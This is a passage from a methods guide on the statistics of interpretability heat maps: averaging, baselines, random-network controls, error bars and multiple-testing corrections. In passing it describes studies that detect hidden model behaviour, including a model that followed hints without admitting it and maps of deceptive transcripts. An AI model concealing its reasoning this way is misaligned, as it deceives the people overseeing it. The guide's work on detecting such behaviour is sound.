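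Prompt A accounts for more than 90% of the raw average. After normalisation, B has a larger effect than A, which is reasonable because the restoration recovered three quarters of what B had lost. But C has the largest effect, even though corruption barely changed its answer and the restoration moved the probability by less than half a percentage point. An author who normalises should set a minimum total effect in advance, leave out prompts below it and report how many were left out.

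If corruption raises the probability on a prompt and the restored run returns exactly to the clean value, the formula gives −1, the same score as a severe failure. Leaving such prompts out or mapping them separately avoids this.

Comparing the raw and normalised maps is also a quick test for mixed mechanisms. If all the prompts behave alike, the two maps should look similar. In the combined data, Saynova and colleagues found a weaker peak at the last subject token after normalising, which suggested that the prompts weren't homogeneous. The peak remained, though. Normalising gives each prompt a similar weight, but it doesn't separate the mechanisms.

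### Medians, histograms and pairs of cells

A map of medians is nearly as easy to make as a map of means. In the example where 33% of prompts have an effect of 0.30, the mean is 0.099 and the median is zero, so a reader who saw both would know that the typical prompt has no effect. But if the share rose from 49% to 51%, the median would jump from zero to 0.30, and the map would not show that 49% of prompts have no effect.

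Medians are particularly useful for keyword ranks in J-lens maps. If *spider* is at rank 5 on 60% of the prompts and rank 20,000 on the rest, its median rank is 5, but its mean rank is about 8,000, which would make the cell look empty. The mean hides a pattern that holds on most prompts, whereas in the causal example it makes a minority pattern look general.

A histogram of one cell shows the whole distribution of its values across prompts. If 33% of prompts were near 0.30 and 67% near zero, the histogram would have two separate peaks and a gap around the mean. A paper doesn't have room for a histogram of every cell, so the author should choose the few cells that the claim depends on, preferably before looking at them. For the fact-recall claim, these would be the middle-layer MLP cell at the last subject token and the late attention cell at the last token.

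A single mechanism can produce a histogram with two peaks. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so effects may bunch at the ends of the range. A corruption that removes the answer on some prompts and hardly affects it on others could also produce two peaks. Repeating the histogram with normalised effects, or separately for confident and unconfident answers, helps rule out these explanations.

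Histograms of single cells may also not show whether the same prompts have effects in both cells. Meng and colleagues proposed a two-step process in which MLPs recall the fact and attention then copies it, so both steps must occur on the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts have an effect of 0.40 at the early site and none at the late one, and the other half have the reverse. The averaged map shows 0.20 at each site, which looks as though every prompt goes through both steps, even though no prompt does.

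A scatter plot shows whether the two steps occur on the same prompts. Each dot is a prompt, with its early effect on one axis and its late effect on the other. Many dots will be high on both axes if the steps occur together, but the dots will lie along the axes if the steps occur on different prompts. An author who already has the single-prompt traces can draw this plot without running the model again.

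### Maps for subgroups

If the author suspects what the different mechanisms are, the most direct remedy is to divide the prompts accordingly and print a map for each group. PRISM groups prompts by their source and the model's answers, so nobody had to look at the traces to assign a prompt to a group. Simpler divisions, such as well-known and obscure subjects or high and low answer probabilities, work the same way. The maps should share a colour scale and show the number of prompts in each group.

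To see whether the scenarios differed on individual prompts as well as on average, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's scenario from its trace. The network received the effects at every layer for three positions: the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. After training on 750 prompts per scenario, it classified 72% of new prompts correctly for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

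Accuracy varied by scenario. For GPT-2 XL, the network identified 91% of the generic prompts but only 55% of the guesswork prompts, which it often misclassified as heuristics or generic text. So the traces contain information about the scenario, but many individual maps are ambiguous. The network may also have relied on incidental differences, such as invented names. And if rewordings of one fact appeared in both the training and test prompts, recognising familiar facts could have raised its score for exact recall.

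A subgroup can itself be a mixture. Saynova and colleagues split heuristics recall by type of shortcut. Some prompts suggested an answer regardless of the subject, while on others the model relied on a person's name. The last token mattered more, relative to the last subject token, on the first type than on the second. This makes sense because the model can complete the first type without using the subject. The map for all heuristics prompts combined both types, which may help explain why it had no decisive position. An author can't keep dividing until no group is mixed, but can check whether the groups that matter to the claim still have two peaks in their histograms.

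### Clustering the single-prompt maps

When there is no obvious way to divide the prompts, an author can use a clustering algorithm. After aligning the prompts, the author turns each map into a list of numbers, so a map with 48 layers and six columns becomes a list of 288. The algorithm groups prompts with similar lists. The author then averages the maps within each cluster and reads the prompts to see what they have in common.

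Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found such groups using circuits instead of heat maps. Their method traces a circuit for a single prompt by finding which signals cause each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, to attend where it does. A signal is the content of a small part of the activation that the head responds to. They applied the method to prompts like the one about Mary and John, in which the model has to predict who receives the drink.

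The circuits formed well-defined clusters. A circuit's cluster depended strongly on the order of the two names in GPT-2, and on finer details of the wording in Pythia, another small model. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Averaging over all the prompts would have produced a single circuit for the task.

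They also compared languages and found that the model reused the same components, but often with language-specific signals. Causal heat maps show only *where* an effect occurs, so similar maps across subgroups don't prove that the subgroups share a mechanism.

Different maps don't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of model and token frequency. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in how the models handled them.

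Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on every frequency. Connections found for only one frequency also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequencies achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common tokens. They call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the search had picked different connections from several that would do the same job. Even repeated searches at the same frequency gave different circuits.

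To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct interventions confirmed that the rules used different components. For copying, the tests could have missed very small differences, and the researchers didn't examine specialisation by token position. But the procedure is useful for anyone making heat maps. If two clusters seem to use different mechanisms, they can take the activations that matter in one cluster, insert them into prompts from the other and see whether the model still behaves as expected.

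### Subgroups chosen after seeing the maps

Clustering algorithms can return clusters even when the data is only noise. Suppose a cell's values across 1,000 prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and all the variation is random. If the author splits the prompts at the mean, the upper half will average about 0.21 and the lower half about −0.01. The two averaged maps would seem to show one group of prompts that uses the mechanism and one that doesn't. A significance test on the same data would also find a significant difference between the halves, because the author sorted the prompts by the value being tested.

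Trying several divisions and keeping the one with the most striking maps carries the same risk of flukes as searching through prompts or keywords.

As with keywords, the remedy is to fix a rule for grouping prompts and test it on new ones. The rule should refer to something other than the cells it is meant to explain, such as "the first name in the sentence is the answer" or "the answer stays the same when the subject is replaced by *He*". If the original groups came from noise, the averaged maps for the two groups of new prompts will both look like the overall average.

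Causal tracing allows an easier check first. If each prompt is run with ten random corruptions, as in the traces by Meng and colleagues, an author could cluster the prompts using five of the corruptions and draw the maps from the other five. Differences caused by the random corruption would mostly disappear, while stable differences between prompts would remain. Because both sets of runs use the same prompts, the author would still need new prompts to find out whether the groups exist beyond the original sample.

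## Adding baselines that show what no mechanism looks like

A pattern can hold up on new prompts and still have nothing to do with the mechanism the author has in mind. A dark cell needs a *baseline*, which is the same map computed where the claimed mechanism should be absent. Suppose *spider* ranks in the top 25 on 70% of riddles about spiders. That is strong evidence that the model identifies the spider if the word ranks that high on only 2% of similar riddles about other animals, but hardly any evidence if it does so on 65% of them.

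### Putting the baseline through the same steps

If a map of 200 cells contains only noise, with values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, its darkest cell will be about 0.27 on average. An author who compares that cell with the same cell in a second noise map will find a value near zero there, and may report an effect of 0.27 that doesn't exist. The fair comparison is between the darkest cells of the two maps. Comparing the same cell in both is fair only if the author chose it before looking. Likewise, the best of twenty prompts should be compared with the best of twenty baseline prompts.

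A mismatch in alignment can also create a difference between the main and baseline maps. In the earlier example with names of one to four tokens, last-token alignment gave a peak of 1.0 and first-token alignment gave a band of 0.25. Aligning the main prompts by last token and the baseline prompts by first token would leave a peak of 0.75 after subtraction, even if the model treated both sets identically.

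If researchers keep only the main prompts that the model answers correctly but keep every baseline prompt, the two heat maps may also differ because the model is more confident on one set.

### Choosing a baseline by the explanation it tests

Each baseline tests a different rival explanation, so an author should start with the one a sceptical reader is most likely to raise.

| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
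|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts without the property | The wording, length or topic produces the pattern | Differences the author forgot to match |
| Keywords matched for frequency | Common words rank highly on any text | Words that rise because they fit the topic |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure finds a contrast between any two groups | Other real differences between the groups |
| Other positions | The pattern appears throughout the text | Why it appears at the claimed position |
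| Random activations | Any disturbance here would change the answer | What the real activations contain |
| A simpler lens | A cruder method would show the same thing | Errors that both methods share |
| A randomly initialised network | The input and architecture produce the pattern without training | Which trained mechanism is responsible |
| The text alone | The visible words already give the answer away | Whether the model uses the information |

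Shuffled labels are useful when a map compares two groups, such as 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts. The author reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of keywords. Keeping the original keywords would make the shuffled maps too pale, because the author picked them to fit the real labels.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used other positions in the model's reply as a baseline. They told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the lens direction for *lightning* throughout the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but not earlier in the reply. This counts against the idea that the added direction simply pushed the model to write "lightning" wherever it could.

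A simpler lens can show whether a complicated method adds anything. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's output. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer early instead of the intermediate steps. The logit lens captured much of the same structure as the J-lens, though less reliably. If a keyword appears in both the J-lens map and a simpler lens's map, the author can make the point with the simpler lens, but if it appears only in the J-lens map, the result depends on the J-lens being right.

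### Telling a model what to think about

The experiment in which models were told to think about one thing while copying a sentence about another depends heavily on its baselines. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they read the lens in the middle of "crookedly", *orange* was the top word across a range of layers, and *lemon* sometimes appeared near the top. In another example, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, and the readout moved from *arithmetic* through *nine* to *seven* in successive layers. In both examples, the readout in the last few layers switched to the next piece of the word the model was copying.

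They then ran many trials under three conditions: an instruction to think about the target, an instruction to ignore it, and no instruction. As before, a trial with a concept or sum counted as a success if the target ranked first in any cell. For a third task, counting the characters in a line, they measured how often the top-ranked numbers were correct. With no instruction, the success rate was near zero. Models told to think about the target succeeded on a substantial fraction of trials, and larger models tended to do better. Models told to ignore it succeeded much less often, but their rate was still above zero.

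The success rule makes the no-instruction condition indispensable. Suppose the copied sentence has 12 tokens and the researchers read 25 layers, which gives 300 cells. If the target came first in each cell with a probability of only 0.2%, and the cells were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.998^{300} \approx 45\%$$

A 50% success rate under the "think about" instruction would then mean very little. Nobody knows in advance how likely each cell is to produce a false success, but the no-instruction condition measures this directly by applying the same rule to similar text.

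But the no-instruction prompt also leaves out the target's name. Perhaps any mention of citrus fruits would put *orange* in the readout, even without an instruction to think about them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this and found that a bare mention could have almost as strong an effect as an instruction to focus. Much of the rise above the baseline may therefore come from naming the concept. Comparing "think about" with "ignore" gives better evidence that models can control what they represent, because both prompts name the target. How well they do so depends on the wording, since "Don't think about" suppressed the target less than "ignore" did.

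The researchers also compared readouts from the same passage under two questions. The next word in the passage should be an adjective, and they asked the model either to predict that word or to name its part of speech. In the readouts, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage when the model had to name the part of speech, and at none when it had to predict the word. The model correctly predicted an adjective, so it must have used the sentence's grammar in both cases. The passage's tokens were the same both times, so they can't explain the difference. The wording of the question might, since only one version mentions parts of speech. A third question that mentions parts of speech without asking for one would test this.

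### Replacing real activations with random ones

In causal maps, a dark cell may just mark a fragile part of the model, where any change would alter the answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, a study of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 32 simple arithmetic word problems.

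The researchers ran each problem with and without the written reasoning. They then copied one attention head's output at a time from the reasoning run into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is". They did this for every token of the reasoning, grouped the results by part of speech, and averaged each group into a heat map with layers on one axis and heads on the other. Since no single head had a meaningful effect, they copied the outputs of the three best heads from each map together.

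They measured success in two ways. Divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those in the reasoning run, from 0 (identical) to 0.693 (completely different). The right answer's lead over its nearest rival differs between the two runs, and margin recovery measures how much of that difference closes.

| Source of the copied activations | Divergence | Margin recovery |
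|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0 |
| Reasoning on the same problem | 0.2415 | 0.1780 |
| Reasoning on a different problem | 0.2594 | 0.0962 |

Activations from a different problem produced 88% of the improvement in divergence but only 54% of the margin recovery. The other problem had different numbers, so most of the improvement in divergence can't depend on the original problem's numbers. Dura and colleagues think the heads carry reasoning signals that are partly reusable across problems. The copied activations may instead carry something more general, such as a signal that working has finished and a number should follow. Testing activations from a step-by-step explanation with no arithmetic would help distinguish these explanations.

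For the random control, the researchers generated a random activation for each head and inserted each one separately. They then ranked the heads by how well the insertion worked and inserted the best ones together. They report that this did not reproduce the improvement. The comparison relies on averages because the two methods can look alike on a single problem. On one addition problem, the divergence was 0.266 with real activations from the same problem and 0.281 with random ones.

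Ranking the heads was the right decision, because it applied selection to the random activations too. But the control used only one random activation per head, while the main method used a separate activation for every token of the reasoning. The control also skipped the grouping by part of speech. A closer match would generate a random activation for every token, with the same size as the real one, and then group, average and select in the same way.

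The value of matching the selection is clearest in a follow-up experiment. Dura and colleagues switched off the selected heads and measured the model's accuracy. These results are for heads selected by divergence:

| Heads switched off | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected using real activations | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected using random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
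| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, switching off the heads selected by the main method made it lose all 21 of its correct answers. That was 12 more than it lost with randomly chosen heads switched off, but only four more than with heads selected using random activations. When heads were selected by margin recovery, that last gap was seven. For direct answers, switching off the heads selected using random activations did more damage than switching off those selected using real activations.

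Dura and colleagues caution that this control isn't purely random, because it can pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The main method can pick out such heads too, which is a good reason to include the control. They attribute the small gaps outside the reasoning condition mainly to using only 32 problems and selecting only three heads per group. That may be right, but those results don't yet show that real activations identify more important heads than noise does.

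### What random networks can appear to know

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each text, and made a heat map with layers on one axis and principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary) on the other. They coloured every cell whose value correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Several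 cells passed this test even though the network had not been trained.

About 5% of cells should pass by chance, so a map of 600 unrelated tests would have around 30 coloured cells. The paper deliberately applies no correction and says these correlations probably wouldn't survive one. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted a review's sentiment better than guessing. A correction for multiple tests wouldn't remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. Random layers can pass along differences between words, and the probe can learn which words go with positive reviews.

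The proposed remedy is to run the entire method on many random versions of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score for the trained network, such as the accuracy of the probe, and $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$ the score for random version $b$ out of $B$. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20. The same formula works for shuffled labels.

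The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment:** Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech:** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places:** Here the researchers used Pythia and kept its trained token vectors, randomising only the layers above them. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the token vectors alone. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was clear.

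None of this shows that BERT ignores sentiment or that its early layers lack grammatical information. As the paper points out, the token vectors already contain much of the information about parts of speech. Comparing BERT with the random network helps separate what the model computes from what it receives as input, so papers that make claims about computation should report the increase over that baseline.

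Randomising every weight would be too easy a baseline for causal tracing, because a random network hasn't learned to complete the Space Needle sentence with "Seattle". Corrupting the subject would barely change the answer, so the map would be almost blank, and nearly any map from a trained model would look impressive beside it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained version of the model, and applying a random rotation to the activations.

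Randomly rotating the activations would be an easy check for a J-lens map, since it requires no new training. A rotation keeps the length of each activation but randomizes its direction. If *fake* still ranks highly after many random rotations, the lens is biased toward that word regardless of what the activation contains.

Beating a random network also doesn't show which explanation is correct. The paper describes a tiny system that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that uses only B, so a comparison with random systems could rule out chance for both. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 shows that the explanation using only B is incomplete, and forcing B to 1 shows the same for the explanation using only A.

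The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because that work is meant to find hypotheses. Someone browsing J-lens maps for ideas doesn't need 100 random networks, but they do need a baseline before presenting one of those ideas as a finding.

### Comparing a readout with the text itself

A J-lens map of a deceptive transcript may show *trick* and *fraud*, but a reader of the transcript might have suspected deception anyway. To show that the lens reveals something hidden, the author has to compare it with a method that uses only the text.

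A reader of Nanda's review described an informal test of this kind in a comment. It used a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The reader knew when this had happened and tried to detect it from the lens readouts. On held-out data, the detector scored 0.746, while TF-IDF, a text-only method that counts words and gives more weight to distinctive ones, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the lens was better than counting words.

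The reader also tested versions of the same inputs without hints, but kept the original labels. With no hidden behaviour to detect, the lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659), which the reader called chance. But the reader didn't name the metric, and if guessing would score 0.5 on it, the whole interval is above chance. One possible reason is that the model follows hints more often on difficult questions, and the lens can detect difficulty even without a hint. If so, the lens gained about 0.16 over the control inputs, rather than 0.25 over guessing, and its gain over the text was about 0.06.

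This is an unreviewed comment about one model, so it provides little evidence about how well the J-lens detects hidden behaviour in general. The design is still good because the two baselines test different explanations. The inputs without hints test whether the detector responds to something other than the hidden behaviour, and the word counter tests whether finding that behaviour requires looking inside the model.

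### Subtracting the baseline map

Suppose an author has 200 prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", each describing a spider differently. The baseline is 200 prompts with the same structure about animals that don't have eight legs. Each cell below shows the percentage of prompts on which the keyword ranks in the top 25 at a fixed middle layer, first for spiders and then for the other animals, followed by the difference. The numbers are invented.

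| Keyword | The word "animal" | End of the description | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* | 100 − 100 = 0 | 85 − 84 = 1 | 60 − 61 = −1 |
| *spider* | 0 − 0 = 0 | 62 − 6 = 56 | 45 − 5 = 40 |
| *eight* | 0 − 0 = 0 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 75 − 65 = 10 |

Subtracting the baseline from the spider map leaves the evidence that the model identifies the spider, but removes most of the evidence that it works out "eight" at the last token. Before subtraction, the *animal* row is darkest overall and *eight* has a strong peak at the last token, so an author might conclude that the model identifies the category, then the spider, and finally works out the number of legs. After subtraction, the *animal* row disappears, because it is equally dark for every animal. The peak for *eight* falls from 75 points to 10, because number words rank highly at the last token whenever the question asks for a number. The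 *spider* row is almost unchanged.

The first column is also a check on the code. All the prompts are identical up to the word "animal", so the differences there must be zero in a left-to-right model.

Subtracting the baseline map removes whatever the two sets of prompts share, including real mechanisms. If both sets ask about an animal, the model may well need to recognise that, but the difference map can't show it. The author should print the original map and the baseline alongside the difference. A baseline near 100% is also a problem because it leaves almost no room for an increase, however strongly the model responds to the main prompts.

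Keyword ranks also don't subtract well. A move from rank 20,000 to rank 10,000 probably means nothing, while a move from rank 100 to rank 1 could be the main finding, yet the first difference is about 100 times larger. Authors can avoid this by using the share of prompts where the keyword ranks in the top 25, as here, or the logarithm of the rank. Whatever the measure, the difference includes the uncertainty of both maps and needs its own interval.

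## Measuring variation between prompts and uncertainty of the mean

An averaged map, with or without a baseline subtracted, would look slightly different if the author had sampled other prompts. The *standard error* of a cell's average is how far that average is likely to be from the average over the whole population of prompts. Unlike the spread from prompt to prompt, it shrinks as the author adds prompts.

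### One cell, step by step

Suppose one cell has these indirect effects on ten unrelated prompts:

0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40

The mean is 0.20. To find the spread, subtract the mean from each value, square the results and add them up, which gives 0.10. Then divide by nine (one less than the number of prompts) and take the square root. The standard error is the spread divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

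$$s=\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{9}}=0.105 \qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{0.105}{\sqrt{10}}=0.033$$

The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.135 to 0.265. With only ten prompts, the spread is a rough estimate, so the multiplier should be 2.26, which widens the interval to 0.125 to 0.275. With 100 prompts, the two multipliers are nearly the same.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same formulas for tests of language models, with test questions in place of prompts. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Hand-picked prompts are not a random draw, so the interval means little for them, as with the bounds on prevalence.

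This cell can be correctly reported as either 0.20 ± 0.105, using the standard deviation between prompts, or 0.20 ± 0.033, using the standard error of the mean. The author checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a question about which of the two the error bars show and which source of variation they capture.

If each prompt's value is 0 or 1, as in a map of prevalence, the standard error simplifies to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of ones. This formula is wrong for graded values and tends to make their confidence intervals too wide. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models had used it for fractional scores. For the ten values above, it would give 0.126, almost four times the correct standard error.

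The bootstrap reaches an interval without a formula:

1. Draw ten values at random from the original ten, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some values will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the means.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining means span the 95% interval.

For this cell, the bootstrap interval is about 0.14 to 0.26, which is slightly too narrow for the same reason that 1.96 was too small a multiplier. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a median or the ratio of two cells.

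### How many prompts an average needs

The coefficient of variation is the spread divided by the mean. It was 0.53 in the example. If an author wants a 95% interval of plus or minus a fraction $r$ of the mean, the number of independent prompts needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times \text{CV}}{r}\right)^2$$

| Coefficient of variation | Interval of ±20% | Interval of ±10% | Interval of ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
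| 0.5 | 24 | 96 | 384 |
| 1.0 | 96 | 384 | 1,537 |
| 2.0 | 384 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts, and so does doubling the coefficient of variation. Pale cells have a mean near zero, so their coefficient can be enormous, and a target of ±10% makes no sense for them. The author can set the target for the few cells that matter to the claim and accept a fixed margin, such as ±0.01, elsewhere. (However narrow it is, the interval is for the mean, which in a mixed population may not resemble any prompt.)

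Causal tracing with random noise has a further source of variation, because the same prompt gives a different value each time the experimenter corrupts it. Miller separates the two sources for models that answer the same question differently on different attempts. Applied to a cell, with $K$ corruptions of each of $n$ prompts, his formula is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{K}\right)$$

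Repeating the corruption reduces only the second term. Suppose both sources have a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Prompts | Corruptions of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0141 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0105 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.0100 |

Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error more here than corrupting each prompt ten times, and it takes a fifth as many runs. An author who treated the 1,000 runs in the second row as 1,000 independent prompts would report a standard error of 0.0045, less than half the true figure. Averaging the ten runs for each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages, avoids this mistake. A J-lens map doesn't have this problem, because the same prompt always gives the same readout.

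### Prompts that share a template

Researchers often make 1,000 prompts by writing ten templates and filling each with 100 names. If one template is easy for the model, the effect may be strong on all 100 prompts made from it, so they aren't 100 independent pieces of evidence.

The within-template correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike such prompts are. A value of 0.2 means that differences between templates account for 20% of the variance. With $m$ prompts per template, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is

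$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{1{,}000}{1+99\times 0.2}\approx 48$$

The 1,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 48 unrelated ones, and the true standard error is 4.6 times what the simple formula gives. Writing more templates helps far more than adding names:

| Templates | Fillings of each | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 |
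| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An author doesn't need to know $\rho$ to correct for this. The clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, estimates the effect from the data:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(S_{i,c}-\bar S)(S_{j,c}-\bar S)}$$

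Here $S_{i,c}$ is the cell's value on prompt $i$ of template $c$, and $\bar S$ is the overall mean. The added term multiplies the deviations of every pair of prompts from the same template. If the two prompts in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated the simple and clustered errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times the simple one. The correction can therefore be large or small, and authors have to calculate it to know its size. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates it for model evaluations.

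The bootstrap can also account for variation between templates if the author resamples whole templates. The author draws ten templates at random from the ten, with replacement, and keeps all 100 prompts from each. If a template is drawn twice, its prompts count twice. The author then averages and repeats as before. Resampling individual prompts instead would keep roughly 100 from each template, so the interval would not include the uncertainty about which templates the author happened to write.

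With only ten templates, the template bootstrap gives intervals about 18% too narrow. If the templates have equal numbers of prompts, it's simpler to average the prompts within each template and compute the interval from the ten averages, using the multiplier of 2.26.

All this assumes that the claim extends to templates the author didn't write. If the claim covers only these ten wordings, the names are the only random part, and the standard error comes from the variation within templates. Prompts can also share more than a template. Saynova and colleagues' exact-recall prompts include many rewordings of the same facts, so the fact would be the natural unit to resample. If the same subjects appear in every template, prompts are related by both template and subject, and resampling templates alone corrects only for the first.

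### Differences from a baseline

When each main prompt has a matching baseline prompt, such as the same question about a different animal, the author can subtract one from the other and calculate the standard error of the differences. Miller recommends this when two models answer the same questions, and gives a formula that shows why it helps:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,r_{AB}}$$

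Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the main and baseline values across pairs. If both maps have a standard error of 0.030 in a cell, the difference has a standard error of 0.042 when the values are uncorrelated and 0.030 when the correlation is 0.5. With uncorrelated values, reaching 0.030 would take twice as many prompts.

### Testing 288 cells at once

A map of 48 layers by six roles has 288 cells. Even if the model treats the main and baseline prompts identically, so that every true difference is zero, each cell's 95% interval has a 5% chance of excluding zero. About 14 cells will therefore appear to show a difference. These cells will probably come in patches, especially if the experiment restores ten layers at a time, because neighbouring cells then share nine of them.

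An author who named one of the 288 cells in advance can use an ordinary confidence interval for it. Otherwise, the author needs a stricter threshold to account for searching all 288.

**Bonferroni correction** divides the 5% by the number of cells. Each cell must then pass at 0.05/288, or about 0.00017, so its average difference must be about 3.75 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The chance of even one false positive anywhere on the map is then at most 5%. The method assumes only that each cell's test is valid on its own. However, it ignores similarity between cells, so it's stricter than necessary when neighbours rise and fall together.

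**The maximum-statistic permutation test** uses the data to set its threshold for significance. *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I* (Groppe, Urbach and Kutas, 2011) explains the test for recordings of brain activity, which have the same problem of many neighbouring measurements. If the main and baseline prompts are equivalent, swapping the labels within a pair changes nothing important. The swap reverses the sign of the difference, as *A Reproducible MEG/EEG Group Study With the MNE Software* points out. The researcher therefore reverses the whole difference map for a random selection of pairs, divides each cell's new average by its standard error, and records the largest result on the map, ignoring its sign. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the most extreme cell tends to be when there is no real difference.

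Here are three cells from an invented example, in standard errors:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Largest, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 4.6 | 2.5 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
| Shuffle 2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Shuffle 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

If 95% of the shuffles have a largest value below 3.4, the threshold is 3.4. Cell A passes and cell B doesn't, although B would have passed if it were the only cell tested. Each pair's map changes sign as a whole, so the shuffled maps keep the similarity between neighbouring cells. If all 288 cells were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one test and the threshold would fall to about 1.96.

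In an experiment with eight participants and 5,226 comparisons, Groppe and colleagues got a threshold of 8.73, compared with 2.36 for a single test. The higher threshold is equivalent to testing each comparison at the 0.005% level, which is less strict than the 0.001% Bonferroni would have required.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent and that their labels are exchangeable when there is no effect. Prompts from the same template aren't independent, so their signs must be flipped together. Very small samples can't reach significance at the 5% level. Five pairs have only 32 possible combinations of signs, and the observed combination and its exact opposite make up 6% of them. A plain causal trace has no second condition to swap with, so flipping its signs tests whether the effects are symmetrical around zero. A skewed distribution can therefore give a significant result even if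 its mean is zero.

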